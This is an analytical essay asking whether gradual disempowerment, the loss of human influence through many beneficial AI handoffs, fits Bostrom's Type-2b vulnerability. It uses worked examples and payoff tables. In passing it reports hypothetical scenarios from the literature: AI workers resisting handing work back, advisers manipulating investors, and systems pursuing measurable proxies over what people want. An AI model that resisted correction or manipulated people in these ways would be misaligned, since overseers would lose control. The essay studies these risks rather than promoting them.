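# Handing Tasks to AI When Each Handoff Helps: Does Gradual Disempowerment Fit the Vulnerable World Hypothesis?

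## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four types

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at governing itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he also classified the ways a technology could cause such devastation. One of his categories, Type-2b, covers catastrophes that a very large number of people cause together through "slightly damaging" actions, such as a more severe form of global warming. Gradual disempowerment resembles this category. It belongs to what *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls "a new class of AI x-risk scenarios" (x-risk is short for existential risk), in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, in effect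 for good, as AI replaces them step by step. Each step is a handoff, in which a person, firm or government decides to let AI perform a function that people performed. But a handoff may well benefit whoever makes it, and some handoffs may hurt nobody at the time, so it is unclear whether gradual disempowerment fits a category defined by slightly damaging actions.

### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent. They also cannot put a ball back. If the urn contains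 a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody will eventually draw it.

In the vulnerable world hypothesis, "technology" includes machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies. A method for running a company or a ministry with hardly any people would therefore count as a technology, as would the AI software that makes the method possible.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like a random process, when technologies grow out of one another in ways that experts could chart. He would have researchers map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He also complains that Bostrom almost never departs from the metaphor, which is a little unfair, since Bostrom gives the balls textures that hint at their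 colour, ties some of them together with elastic bands, and recommends slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Their dispute is about how much warning people could get, which doesn't affect the structure of a catastrophe made of many small acts. Ćirković also raises a more relevant difficulty against his own proposal, that the biggest threats may work through society and culture and so be very hard to predict, as with a technology that distorts public discussion across the world. Gradual disempowerment would be a threat of this kind.

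The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A civilization could therefore draw a black ball and survive if its institutions had changed enough beforehand. Finding an affordable defence can also close a vulnerability later.

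The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the current world order, and it has three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murder, for example, still happens in well-run states that try hard to prevent it. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or protect global commons, especially when states believe that their vital security interests are at stake.

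The last feature is that actors' motives vary widely. Many individuals and states act to a substantial degree on perceived self-interest, and Bostrom lists everyday motives: money, power, status, comfort and convenience. A few actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. They matter a great deal for some of his types but not at all for Type-2b, where everyday motives are enough to cause the harm.

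Bostrom also defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent would now be about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. By the estimates Bostrom cites, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. The threshold is still well below human extinction, which belongs to a separate existential-risk version of the hypothesis. Bostrom sets it there because he wants to know when the danger would be grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or a strong world government, and a disaster far short of extinction could be that grave.

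Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He and Matthew van der Merwe took the same position in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter version for general readers. The typology does not depend on whether the hypothesis is true, so one can ask whether a process has the structure of a Type-2b case without believing that the urn holds a black ball. Though Bostrom does not put it this way, a convincing real example of any of the types would be a strong reason to think the hypothesis true, if it was likely to arrive before the world had the means to deal with it.

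### The four types

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed every battery and window pane from circulation. Sooner or later, some people would have used the method out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion.

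In the "easy nukes" scenario, civilization is devastated because hundreds of people, out of the whole human population, each destroy a city independently. None of them has to be able to devastate civilization alone. Separate acts therefore add up in this scenario as they do in Type-2b, but each act is much larger and far fewer people would want to commit it.

Type-2 vulnerabilities arise when the incentives for actions that lead to destruction become stronger, though destruction itself need not become easier. In a Type-2a vulnerability, existing technology enables powerful actors, usually states, to devastate civilization, and in the default condition they have incentives to use that ability. Bostrom illustrates this with a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and hit back, partly because missile submarines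 were so hard to find. That removed much of the reason to attack first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, while the other side would have perished. Even if neither government wanted a war, each would have had reason to start one merely because it feared that the other was about to.

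Type-2b requires nobody with that much power. Such a vulnerability exists when, at some level of technology and in the default condition, a great many actors have incentives to do something "slightly damaging", and the combined effect of what they do is civilizational devastation. The example is "worse global warming", and it is worse because Bostrom does not think that the real thing clearly reaches his threshold. He cites typical forecasts of 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 in the absence of significant action. The outlook has since improved somewhat. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme expected 2.8°C on current policies, and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, as the Deccan Chronicle reported in *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). (The baselines differ: Bostrom counts from the year 2000, the UN from pre-industrial times.)

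To turn global warming into a threat to civilization, Bostrom imagines different facts. The climate could have been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the same emissions caused 15 or 20°C of warming. Fossil fuels could have been more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive. The scenario may also have to assume that nobody can cool the planet artificially. Bostrom concedes in a note that complex life might never have evolved on a planet with such a sensitive climate, and offers an alternative closer to reality. Chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that governments phased out to save the ozone layer, are also potent greenhouse gases. Industry could have found far more uses for them, with dramatic effects on the climate that were delayed and cumulative.

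In another of Bostrom's variations, which bears closely on AI handoffs, greenhouse gases could have built up at first "without much observable or detrimental effect" before temperatures shot up abruptly. People who drove and heated their homes during the first phase would have enjoyed the benefits and seen almost no damage. Bostrom presents this as another way for a Type-2b problem to be worse, and he gives no sign that the delay would take the case out of that category. He does not discuss what the delay implies for the words "slightly damaging", but an early emission would still leave gas in the air that later does harm.

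Bostrom briefly mentions one other Type-2b scenario, a "runaway mob" that kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, growing larger and more formidable as it goes. Unlike a driver who burns petrol for convenience, a recruit to the mob presumably joins to stay alive, and every earlier recruit has made refusal more dangerous. If that reading is right, the incentives in a Type-2b case can include pressure as well as profit, and the actors can create that pressure for one another.

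Type-0, the remaining type, covers accidents in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its discovery leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed the possibility put the chance at close to zero, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis can itself contain a mistake. American scientists calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck, as distinct from failures of coordination. Bostrom and van der Merwe's shorter account includes only the other three types.

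### Ordinary motives, large and small actors

Types 2a and 2b belong together because in both, the incentives would lead a wide range of normally motivated actors to do what causes the damage, whereas blowing up a city under "easy nukes" takes very unusual values. Bostrom argues that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of those able to drive a car or cut down a few trees chose to do so. Similarly, a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would ever choose to. For Type-2b, the motives need not be strong. He thinks that a private saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population.

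In a Type-2a case, a state with a safe first strike can devastate civilization by itself, whereas the actors in a Type-2b case are "individually insignificant". A more peaceable outlook in even a few powerful states could therefore make a Type-2a situation much safer, but in a Type-2b situation, Bostrom says, one actor's decision to be more cautious "would do basically nothing". A Type-2b problem may leave more room for error in enforcement. Dangerous levels of emissions, for example, take time to build up, so governments can penalize polluters after the fact and tolerate a few who escape. Getting enough states to adopt the rules is harder, since each would like the others to bear the cost.

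Private benefit therefore cannot by itself keep gradual disempowerment out of Type-2b, because the category already assumes private benefit or a similarly strong incentive. Bostrom's drivers benefit from driving, just as a firm may benefit from letting AI keep its accounts. But driving also emits carbon dioxide, which does the damage the definition requires, while AI bookkeeping has no equally obvious harmful by-product.

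## How gradual disempowerment works and who gains from each handoff

If AI bookkeeping contributes to a catastrophe, it must do so mainly because people no longer keep the books. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could matter. They contend that people keep their influence over the economy, culture and the state largely because those systems cannot run without them, and that AI could end this dependence through many ordinary decisions, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They published a version that July as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

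### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and other large systems are currently fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. They do not claim that the systems are just, and they note that markets still sustain human trafficking. The alignment is also not guaranteed. States have seized property and revoked rights, sometimes only a few years after they seemed quite safe to live in.

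The second claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that explicit and implicit control keep the systems aligned. People exert explicit control when they deliberately try to steer an institution, for example by voting, boycotting a company or buying from firms whose conduct they approve of. Implicit control comes from the institution's need for human work and thought, and doesn't require anyone to exercise it deliberately. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply coffee mostly out of self-interest, for example, and the buyer has money to pay for it because somebody else needs the buyer's work. The paper reports that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century.

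Governments depend on people in a similar way. A dictator can cancel elections but still needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry guns, and those people can work slowly or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control may matter more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. The two also overlap. A strike is explicit because workers choose it, but it puts pressure on the employer only because the employer needs them.

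The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that people lose both kinds of control as the systems come to need them less. A union has little leverage over an employer who can use AI instead, and consumers without wages have little to spend. For states, the closest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil revenue or other rents. Its rulers have less reason to listen to citizens because they don't need their taxes, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This is decent evidence that rulers respond to those they depend on, but it covers only dependence on taxes. Rentier states still employ human police officers and clerks, so they don't show what happens when a state needs its people for almost nothing.

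Some systems already reward conduct that is bad for people. The fourth claim is that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. For example, recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive, and a more capable system could find weaknesses in human psychology faster.

The fifth claim is that trouble in one system can spread to the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the trouble from one system to another. If AI did most of the work and the state redistributed the proceeds to everybody, people would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

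The last claim is that if the systems drift away from human interests together, people will lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes. They might even be unable to feed themselves, though Kulveit and colleagues also describe milder versions in which people stay rich but lose their influence.

The loss must also be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained why it might be. He imagined that people had delegated all their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers, by then doing almost everything in the world, would resist giving it back and could succeed. The lack of an alternative would be an obstacle even if every AI worker were perfectly obedient.

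None of the six claims requires an AI system to misbehave. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the same point about what they call systemic risks, which emerge from the way AI fits into society. It is very unclear how likely all this is, and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which takes the argument seriously in *Gradual disempowerment*, also says it is very uncertain. One counter-argument it lists is that if people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems will help them deal with this one. Kulveit and colleagues have some sympathy with this, since they propose developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with the competition. Such delegates might preserve explicit control, but they would not make employers or governments need people again.

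### A firm, a ministry and a voter

Kulveit and colleagues list the choice of suppliers among the decisions that businesses may give to AI, but they don't work through an example. Suppose a clothing company replaces the six buyers who choose its fabric mills with an AI system that compares prices, negotiates and places orders. The owners gain because the company spends less on salaries and perhaps less on fabric. Customers gain too if the company cuts its prices.

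Even if the company finds equally good jobs for any buyers it replaces, it loses the restraint they placed on it. A buyer who visits a mill and finds the fire exits locked can refuse to order from it, even if nobody told her to check the exits. Managers can keep explicit control over fire exits by writing a rule into the AI's instructions, but they can't write down everything a decent buyer might object to. An AI trained to care about safety might object too, but that restraint would depend on whoever trained it rather than on six people whom the company needs and who could walk out.

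Australia's Department of Social Services has made a more cautious handoff. Its staff use Microsoft Copilot and other tools for jobs such as summarising documents, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, which describes the department's AI statement of January 2026. The tracker is a website that uses an AI model to summarise changes in Australian agencies' statements about AI. The department says it does not use AI to deal directly with the public or for activities that significantly affect individuals, and that a person checks every output before anyone acts on it. Officials presumably save time, and the public gains if they use that time well.

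Human control weakens very little here as long as the checks are real. But an official who checks a summary without reading the document will notice an odd sentence and miss an omission, so the software partly determines what gets considered. A ministry that let AI decide benefit claims would give up much more control. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials currently apply the letter of the law with some discretion. A caseworker who sees that a rule is about to ruin somebody can look for an exception, complain to a superior or tell a journalist. If software decided the claims, the government would get faster and more consistent decisions, and fewer people would be in a position to object. Officials could review the software's decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the reviewers would need more AI to understand them.

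The benefit of a handoff is easiest to see when a person relies on an AI adviser. Such advisers are cheap and patient, and Kulveit and colleagues expect many people to get their news, analysis and even therapy from AI. A voter who asks one which candidate to support saves an evening of reading and may well choose better than she would have alone. The company that sells the adviser also gains. The voter's explicit control seems untouched because she still casts the vote, but the adviser helped form the judgement behind it.

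She also plays a smaller part in deciding which ideas spread. Until now ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as an imperfect guardrail, and it would weaken if AI systems produced, selected and passed on most of what people read.

### Better off than what?

Someone benefits in each of these cases, but whether those who hand off a task are better off depends on what the handoff is compared with. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists many incentives to adopt AI but does not sort them by whether the adopter ends up better off, although the choice of comparison affects what "privately beneficial" means.

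Some gains from a handoff are real, meaning that whoever makes it would keep them even if everyone else made the same handoff. The voter's free evening and the time an official saves on a long report are examples. Other savings look real to a company but are partly losses to someone else. Kulveit and colleagues observe that human labour comes with minimum wages, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. A company that replaces a worker may therefore save money that the state loses. They also note that AI officials, if a government can control them, will not challenge its orders out of personal conviction. For a ruler, that loss of human control is itself a real gain.

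Other handoffs help only by letting a company get ahead of a rival that has not made them, or keep up with one that has. In an invented example, two clothing companies each make £10 million a year in profit. An AI purchasing system costs £1 million a year more to run than the buyers it replaces, but a company that has it while its rival does not can follow fashion faster and take £3 million of the rival's yearly profit. If both have it, neither takes profit from the other. The table gives one company's yearly profit.

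| | Rival keeps its buyers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its buyers | £10 million | £7 million |
| Company automates | £12 million | £9 million |

A company earns more by automating, whatever its rival does. If it moves first, it goes from £10 million to £12 million and gains on its rival. If it moves second, it goes from £7 million to £9 million, and does so to avoid being displaced. Yet once both have automated, each earns £9 million, which is £1 million less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the system also saved each company £2 million, both would earn £11 million and be better off than if neither had automated. The table leaves out customers, who might benefit if the companies competed by cutting prices.

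In practice, the motives are mixed. On 1 September 2026, a British minister answering a question about AI and the welfare system cited both AI's potential benefits for the economy and society and, in the same sentence, the government's wish to keep the country "at the forefront" of the transition (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The second aim is competitive because countries cannot all be at the forefront, though they could all enjoy the benefits at once.

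Kulveit and colleagues emphasize displacement. Their summary states without qualification that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced by those who do not. The body of their paper is more careful, saying that companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage. 80,000 Hours describes a gentler beginning, in which the first firms and politicians to use AI do well, their competitors copy them, and nobody feels disempowered yet.

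The pressure to hand over a task depends on how well AI does it. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, examines the company's own use of AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks to do with running the models. A laboratory that insisted on having people watch every training run might well fall behind, but handing over all its coding for running models would, on these figures, harm it whatever its rivals did. As the agents improve, more handoffs will bring a competitive advantage.

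OpenAI may also be an example of delegation under rivalry. In September 2026 it described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Someone who wanted everybody to slow down but saw no point in stopping alone would behave like this. So would someone who valued the research for its own sake and worried about it, so the episode isn't enough to tell which motive is at work.

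### Knitted cardigans and easy measurements

Bostrom described a version of this idea in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), fifteen years before he defined Type-2b. He imagined people who have copied their minds into computers and start buying mental functions from specialists. They buy one module for arithmetic, another for language, and eventually an "executive" module that runs their lives in line with their own goals. Those who prefer to do these things themselves enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and in time the others outcompete them. The result could be a rich and technically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

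People in that story lose consciousness, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence, but the process is much the same. Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, and people who abstain fall behind. Bostrom also distinguished dying out from surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He thought even the second outcome would be a disaster, because it would waste so much of what the future could have held.

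He also explained why the market might not prevent it. A million people may all want beings who enjoy life to exist far in the future, but each sees that their own contribution would make a negligible difference and spends the money on something else. This closely resembles his later description of Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which the actors are "individually insignificant". He preferred taxing outsourcing to banning it, so that people would still outsource the tasks where it helped most. But if only one country taxed outsourcing, it would lose ground to more productive rivals, so he thought that only a world order with a single highest decision-maker could make the policy last. He wanted only to cast doubt on the belief that evolution can be trusted to go well, and did not predict that any of this would happen.

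Kulveit and colleagues cite other works by Bostrom, but their argument is closer to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which they also cite. Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train a machine to persuade somebody than to help that person find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. In his scenario, society gets much better at reaching measurable goals as machine learning spreads, but these goals gradually diverge from what people care about. For example, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect on the world. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

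Christiano attributes this to a failure to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to AI that follows its instructions properly, so it covers many more handoffs, including those in which the user gets exactly what she asked for. They also quote a 2023 scenario by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because the deals go through faster. In that scenario, a firm that keeps its human staff could lose trading partners as well as customers.

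### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, argues that these forecasts leave out most of what people would do in response. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and a related scenario by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both, he argues, feedback only makes the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Yet new technology has often provoked opposition. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects more of this, partly because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because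 the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently.

Kulveit and colleagues describe some counteracting feedback as well as reinforcing feedback. Societies slowly develop "antibodies" to dangers such as spam and online radicalization, and the paper proposes compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. But they expect these checks to be weak. Each restriction means giving up something valuable, so firms have a reason to get round it, and a country that adopts one alone may lose power relative to more automated countries. AI could also help the police predict and shut down protests. Christiano foresaw something similar, with popular reform movements aiming at the wrong targets and states that slow down falling behind economically and militarily. Jedlička has found a real gap, though, because none of them explains when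 people would organise or what would make a movement succeed.

He shows that resistance is likely, but his own examples don't show that it would work. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

Strikes work while employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. Both depend on the implicit control that handoffs gradually reduce, so people who wait until they feel powerless may have already lost their best means of resistance. Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" is one answer to this problem, though he does not present it as one. He argues that people may react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI before it arrives, strongly enough to change how companies develop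 it or governments regulate it. People who acted that early would still have leverage, but they would find it harder to recruit others because early handoffs are often pleasant and profitable.

The objection matters for the comparison with Type-2b because a Type-2b vulnerability must lead to devastation in the semi-anarchic default condition, which already includes strikes, protests and national laws. If these were enough to stop the process, gradual disempowerment would not be a vulnerability of any type. Kulveit and colleagues think successful resistance would depend on international coordination under growing pressure. If they are right, people could still succeed, but they might have to leave the default condition to do it.

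## What "slightly damaging" requires of an act

Few people would dispute that a driver who burns petrol does a little damage. It is less clear that an official does any damage by letting software summarise a report, even if her decision is one of the many handoffs through which people lose influence. Her decision could belong to a Type-2b vulnerability only if it counts as "slightly damaging", and Bostrom does not explain what that requires.

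"Slightly damaging" could mean that the act harms whoever does it, that it harms other people, or that it does more harm than good, counting everyone's gains and losses. On the loosest reading, the contributory one, the act need only add to a total that becomes harmful, even if nobody is worse off at the time.

Ordinary examples show how these meanings differ. A man who smokes alone harms mainly himself. A baker who opens next door to a worse baker harms her by taking her customers, but the neighbourhood gets better bread, and the change may well do more good than harm. A patient who takes antibiotics for a serious infection recovers and harms no identifiable person, but she adds slightly to the resistance that may one day make the drug useless.

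A privately beneficial handoff by definition leaves whoever makes it better off, but it can still be damaging in the other senses. When the clothing company replaces its six buyers with an AI system, the handoff harms others if some of the buyers end up in worse jobs. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how their losses compare with the owners' profits and the customers' savings. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, the handoff also contributes to the loss of that influence, since the company now depends on six fewer people. The official's summary, provided she checks it properly, probably harms nobody and does some good, so only the contributory reading could make it "slightly damaging".

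### Private benefit is part of the category

Bostrom must have meant Type-2b to include acts that benefit the people who take them. The abstract of his paper mentions an "economically advantageous process" with disastrous side effects for the rest of the world, and a later thought experiment describes an action that almost anybody can take and that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their yearly income. The action also harms others (a negative externality), and if half the world's population takes it, the combined harm devastates civilization. Few people take it when X is zero, but more do as X rises.

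Bostrom suggests that an X below 1 per cent might tempt half the population, citing how little most people give to global charity. He admits that people might sacrifice more to avoid adding to a global harm than to bring about a global good. The charity evidence only weakly supports any particular number. But the argument requires only that X be small, and people do fly and drive to save modest amounts of time and money. He adds that if people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent instead of 1 to tempt half of them, this would prevent the devastation only if the private gain lay between those two figures.

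The thought experiment also implies a rough figure for the harm, which Bostrom does not calculate. Suppose there are 1,000 people with incomes of 1,000 each, and X is 1 per cent, so that each person who acts gains 10. If 500 people act, they gain 5,000 in total. The economic version of Bostrom's threshold is a fall in total income of more than half that lasts over a decade. For income to fall that far, their actions must cost more than 505,000 altogether, or 1,010 each, which is over a hundred times what each of them gains. The ratio is the same for a population of eight billion. If the cost falls evenly on all 1,000 people, each person who acts bears only about 1 of the 1,010 their own action costs, and so still gains almost 9 by acting.

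On average, then, the acts in this example do vastly more harm than good. But the harm could build up unevenly over the 500 acts. The example would still hold if the first hundred people to act did negligible harm and the last hundred did most of it.

### Two sentences that do not quite match

The best evidence for the contributory reading is the sentence that introduces the definition. In it, Bostrom writes that each of many insignificant actors has an incentive to do something that "contributes slightly to what cumulatively becomes a civilization-devastating problem". A colon joins this sentence to the formal definition, which calls the action "slightly damaging", so he evidently took the two wordings to be equivalent. But they differ, because an act can contribute to something that is not yet a problem, and "becomes" suggests that the problem may appear only as the contributions accumulate.

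Bostrom's remarks elsewhere in the paper support both answers to whether a "slightly damaging" act must do harm on its own. He calls the income-saving action in the thought experiment "antisocial" and describes the actors in a Type-2b case as having incentives "to behave destructively", which would be a strange description of an official who uses AI to get through a long report in limited time. On the other hand, he argues that global warming would be no problem if there were only a few drivers. If he is right, the harm comes from the number of people driving, and a lone motorist would not be contributing to any problem.

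If the combined effect of a set of acts is devastation, the acts have more or less automatically contributed to it, so the contributory reading makes the words "slightly damaging" nearly redundant. This is a good argument for a stricter reading, since people who interpret definitions usually assume that each phrase adds to the meaning. But Bostrom was writing about emissions, which both contribute and do damage, so he had no occasion to choose between the two readings. He also locates the root of the problem in incentives and a lack of coordination, which are the same whether or not each act was harmful when performed. The contributory reading fits the purpose of the category better, while the literal words of the definition favour requiring at least some harm from each act.

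Philosophers had already used "harm" in the looser way. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, described an "accumulative harm" as one that the actions of many people bring about when no single person's action is enough to cause it. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, illustrates this with cars. No single car emits enough exhaust to hurt anyone, but the exhaust from many can reach an unhealthy level. Feinberg's definition also allows for an act that is too small to cause an illness alone but might make it a little worse, whereas the single car in Kernohan's example does no harm at all. The contributory reading covers both possibilities. Kernohan also argues that the language of individual rights cannot justify protecting people from accumulative harms that affect the public at large, and that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead. This use of "harm" is a precedent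 for counting pollution as a harm even when no single car does any, although it doesn't prove that Bostrom had the same idea in mind.

### The herdsman and the state of the pasture

Bostrom includes "the very worst kinds of tragedy of the commons" among the problems a strong system of global governance would have to handle. The phrase comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which uses the example of a pasture open to all. Each herdsman considers whether to add one more animal. He receives all the proceeds when he sells it, so his gain is nearly +1. The animal also adds to overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his share is only a fraction of −1, or a hundredth if there are a hundred herdsmen. He adds the animal, then another, and so does everybody else until the pasture is ruined.

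Taken literally, the arithmetic is slightly off, because a gain of nearly 1 and a shared loss of 1 almost cancel out. Each extra animal would leave the herdsmen as a group only a little worse off, and it is hard to see how that ends in ruin. Ruin requires the harm from each added animal to grow as the pasture fills up. Hardin plainly has something like this in mind, because in his story the arrangement works well for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds well below what the land can carry. An extra cow in those years may do the other herdsmen no harm, but an equally sensible herdsman who adds one a few generations later helps to destroy the pasture.

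Hardin concludes from this that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. Dumping waste on an empty frontier doesn't harm the public because there is no public there, and a plainsman 150 years before Hardin wrote could kill a bison and eat only its tongue without being wasteful in any important sense. Applied to Type-2b, the principle suggests that "slightly damaging" may describe a kind of action at the scale on which people perform it. Adding cattle to a crowded pasture damages it, even though adding cattle to the same pasture once did no harm.

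The philosopher Elizabeth Kahn argues in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* that an extra sheep doesn't necessarily degrade the land and in some circumstances improves it, though too many sheep will destroy its usefulness. She calls the result an "essentially aggregative harm", because none of the contributing acts would produce it without the others and it is more than a sum of small harms. The harm can't be attributed to the last sheep either, because the herders all graze their animals at the same time. And since sheep breed, a herder decides whether to kill a lamb, rather than whether to add one. Firms may be in a similar position with AI. Many will hand over tasks without dismissing anybody, by not replacing the bookkeeper who retires.

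If handoffs wear out a shared resource, as herdsmen wear out a common pasture, that resource is the leverage people have because firms and governments need them. The comparison is imperfect because herdsmen depend on the pasture they wear out, whereas many of the people who lose leverage when a company automates will never have made an important handoff themselves. This makes the problem worse, because even less of the harm falls on those who decide.

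Kahn also discusses a case in which each act is wrong in itself and the total is a further wrong. If people hunt a species for pleasure until none are left, every killing may be wrong, but extinction is an additional harm, which doesn't occur if some of the animals survive, however many are killed. Handoffs can also cause both kinds of harm. When the clothing company dismisses its buyers, the buyers lose wages, and separately, people lose a little leverage over the company. The argument shouldn't rely on the lost wages, even though they would make the handoff "slightly damaging" on nearly any reading. If the company found every buyer an equally good job, the handoff would contribute just as much to disempowerment.

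### A thousand firms

Invented numbers make the difference between the readings easier to see. Suppose 1,000 identical firms can each make one handoff. Each handoff gains the firm that makes it 10 a year, and any loss it causes is spread evenly across all 1,000 firms, including that one.

In case A, each handoff gains 10 for the firm that makes it and costs 15 in total, shared equally among all 1,000 firms. The firm making the handoff bears 0.015 of that cost, so it is 9.985 better off. The other 999 firms lose 14.985 between them, so the firms as a group lose 5. If all 1,000 firms make the handoff, each gains 10 but bears costs of 15, and together they lose 5,000.

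This is the prisoner's dilemma of the two clothing companies on a larger scale. Once 667 firms have made the handoff, even those firms are slightly worse off than if none had. But each of the remaining 333 can still gain 9.985 by making the handoff, and a firm that reversed its handoff would lose the same amount. Every handoff in case A harms others and does more harm than good, so despite the private benefit, case A has the structure of a Type-2b problem on any reading except the one that requires an act to harm whoever performs it.

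Case B keeps the gain of 10 but lets the cost grow as handoffs become more common. The total cost is 0.015 times the square of the number of handoffs. One handoff therefore costs 0.015, ten cost 1.5, and a thousand cost 15,000, the same as in case A. The cost added by the nth handoff is 0.015 × (2n − 1), which gives these figures:

| Handoff | Cost it adds | Maker's net gain | Net effect on all firms |
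|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.015 | 10.000 | +9.985 |
| 333rd | 9.975 | 9.990 | +0.025 |
| 334th | 10.005 | 9.990 | −0.005 |
| 1,000th | 29.985 | 9.970 | −19.985 |

The first 333 handoffs do more good than harm, and by then the firms are about 1,667 better off in total. Every later handoff does more harm than good. The surplus is gone by the 667th, and once all 1,000 firms have handed off tasks, they have lost 5,000 in total, just as in case A. A fee or a cap could in principle stop the process near the 333rd handoff. The firms' own incentives will not stop it, because the gain to the firm making the handoff hardly changes from the first to the last.

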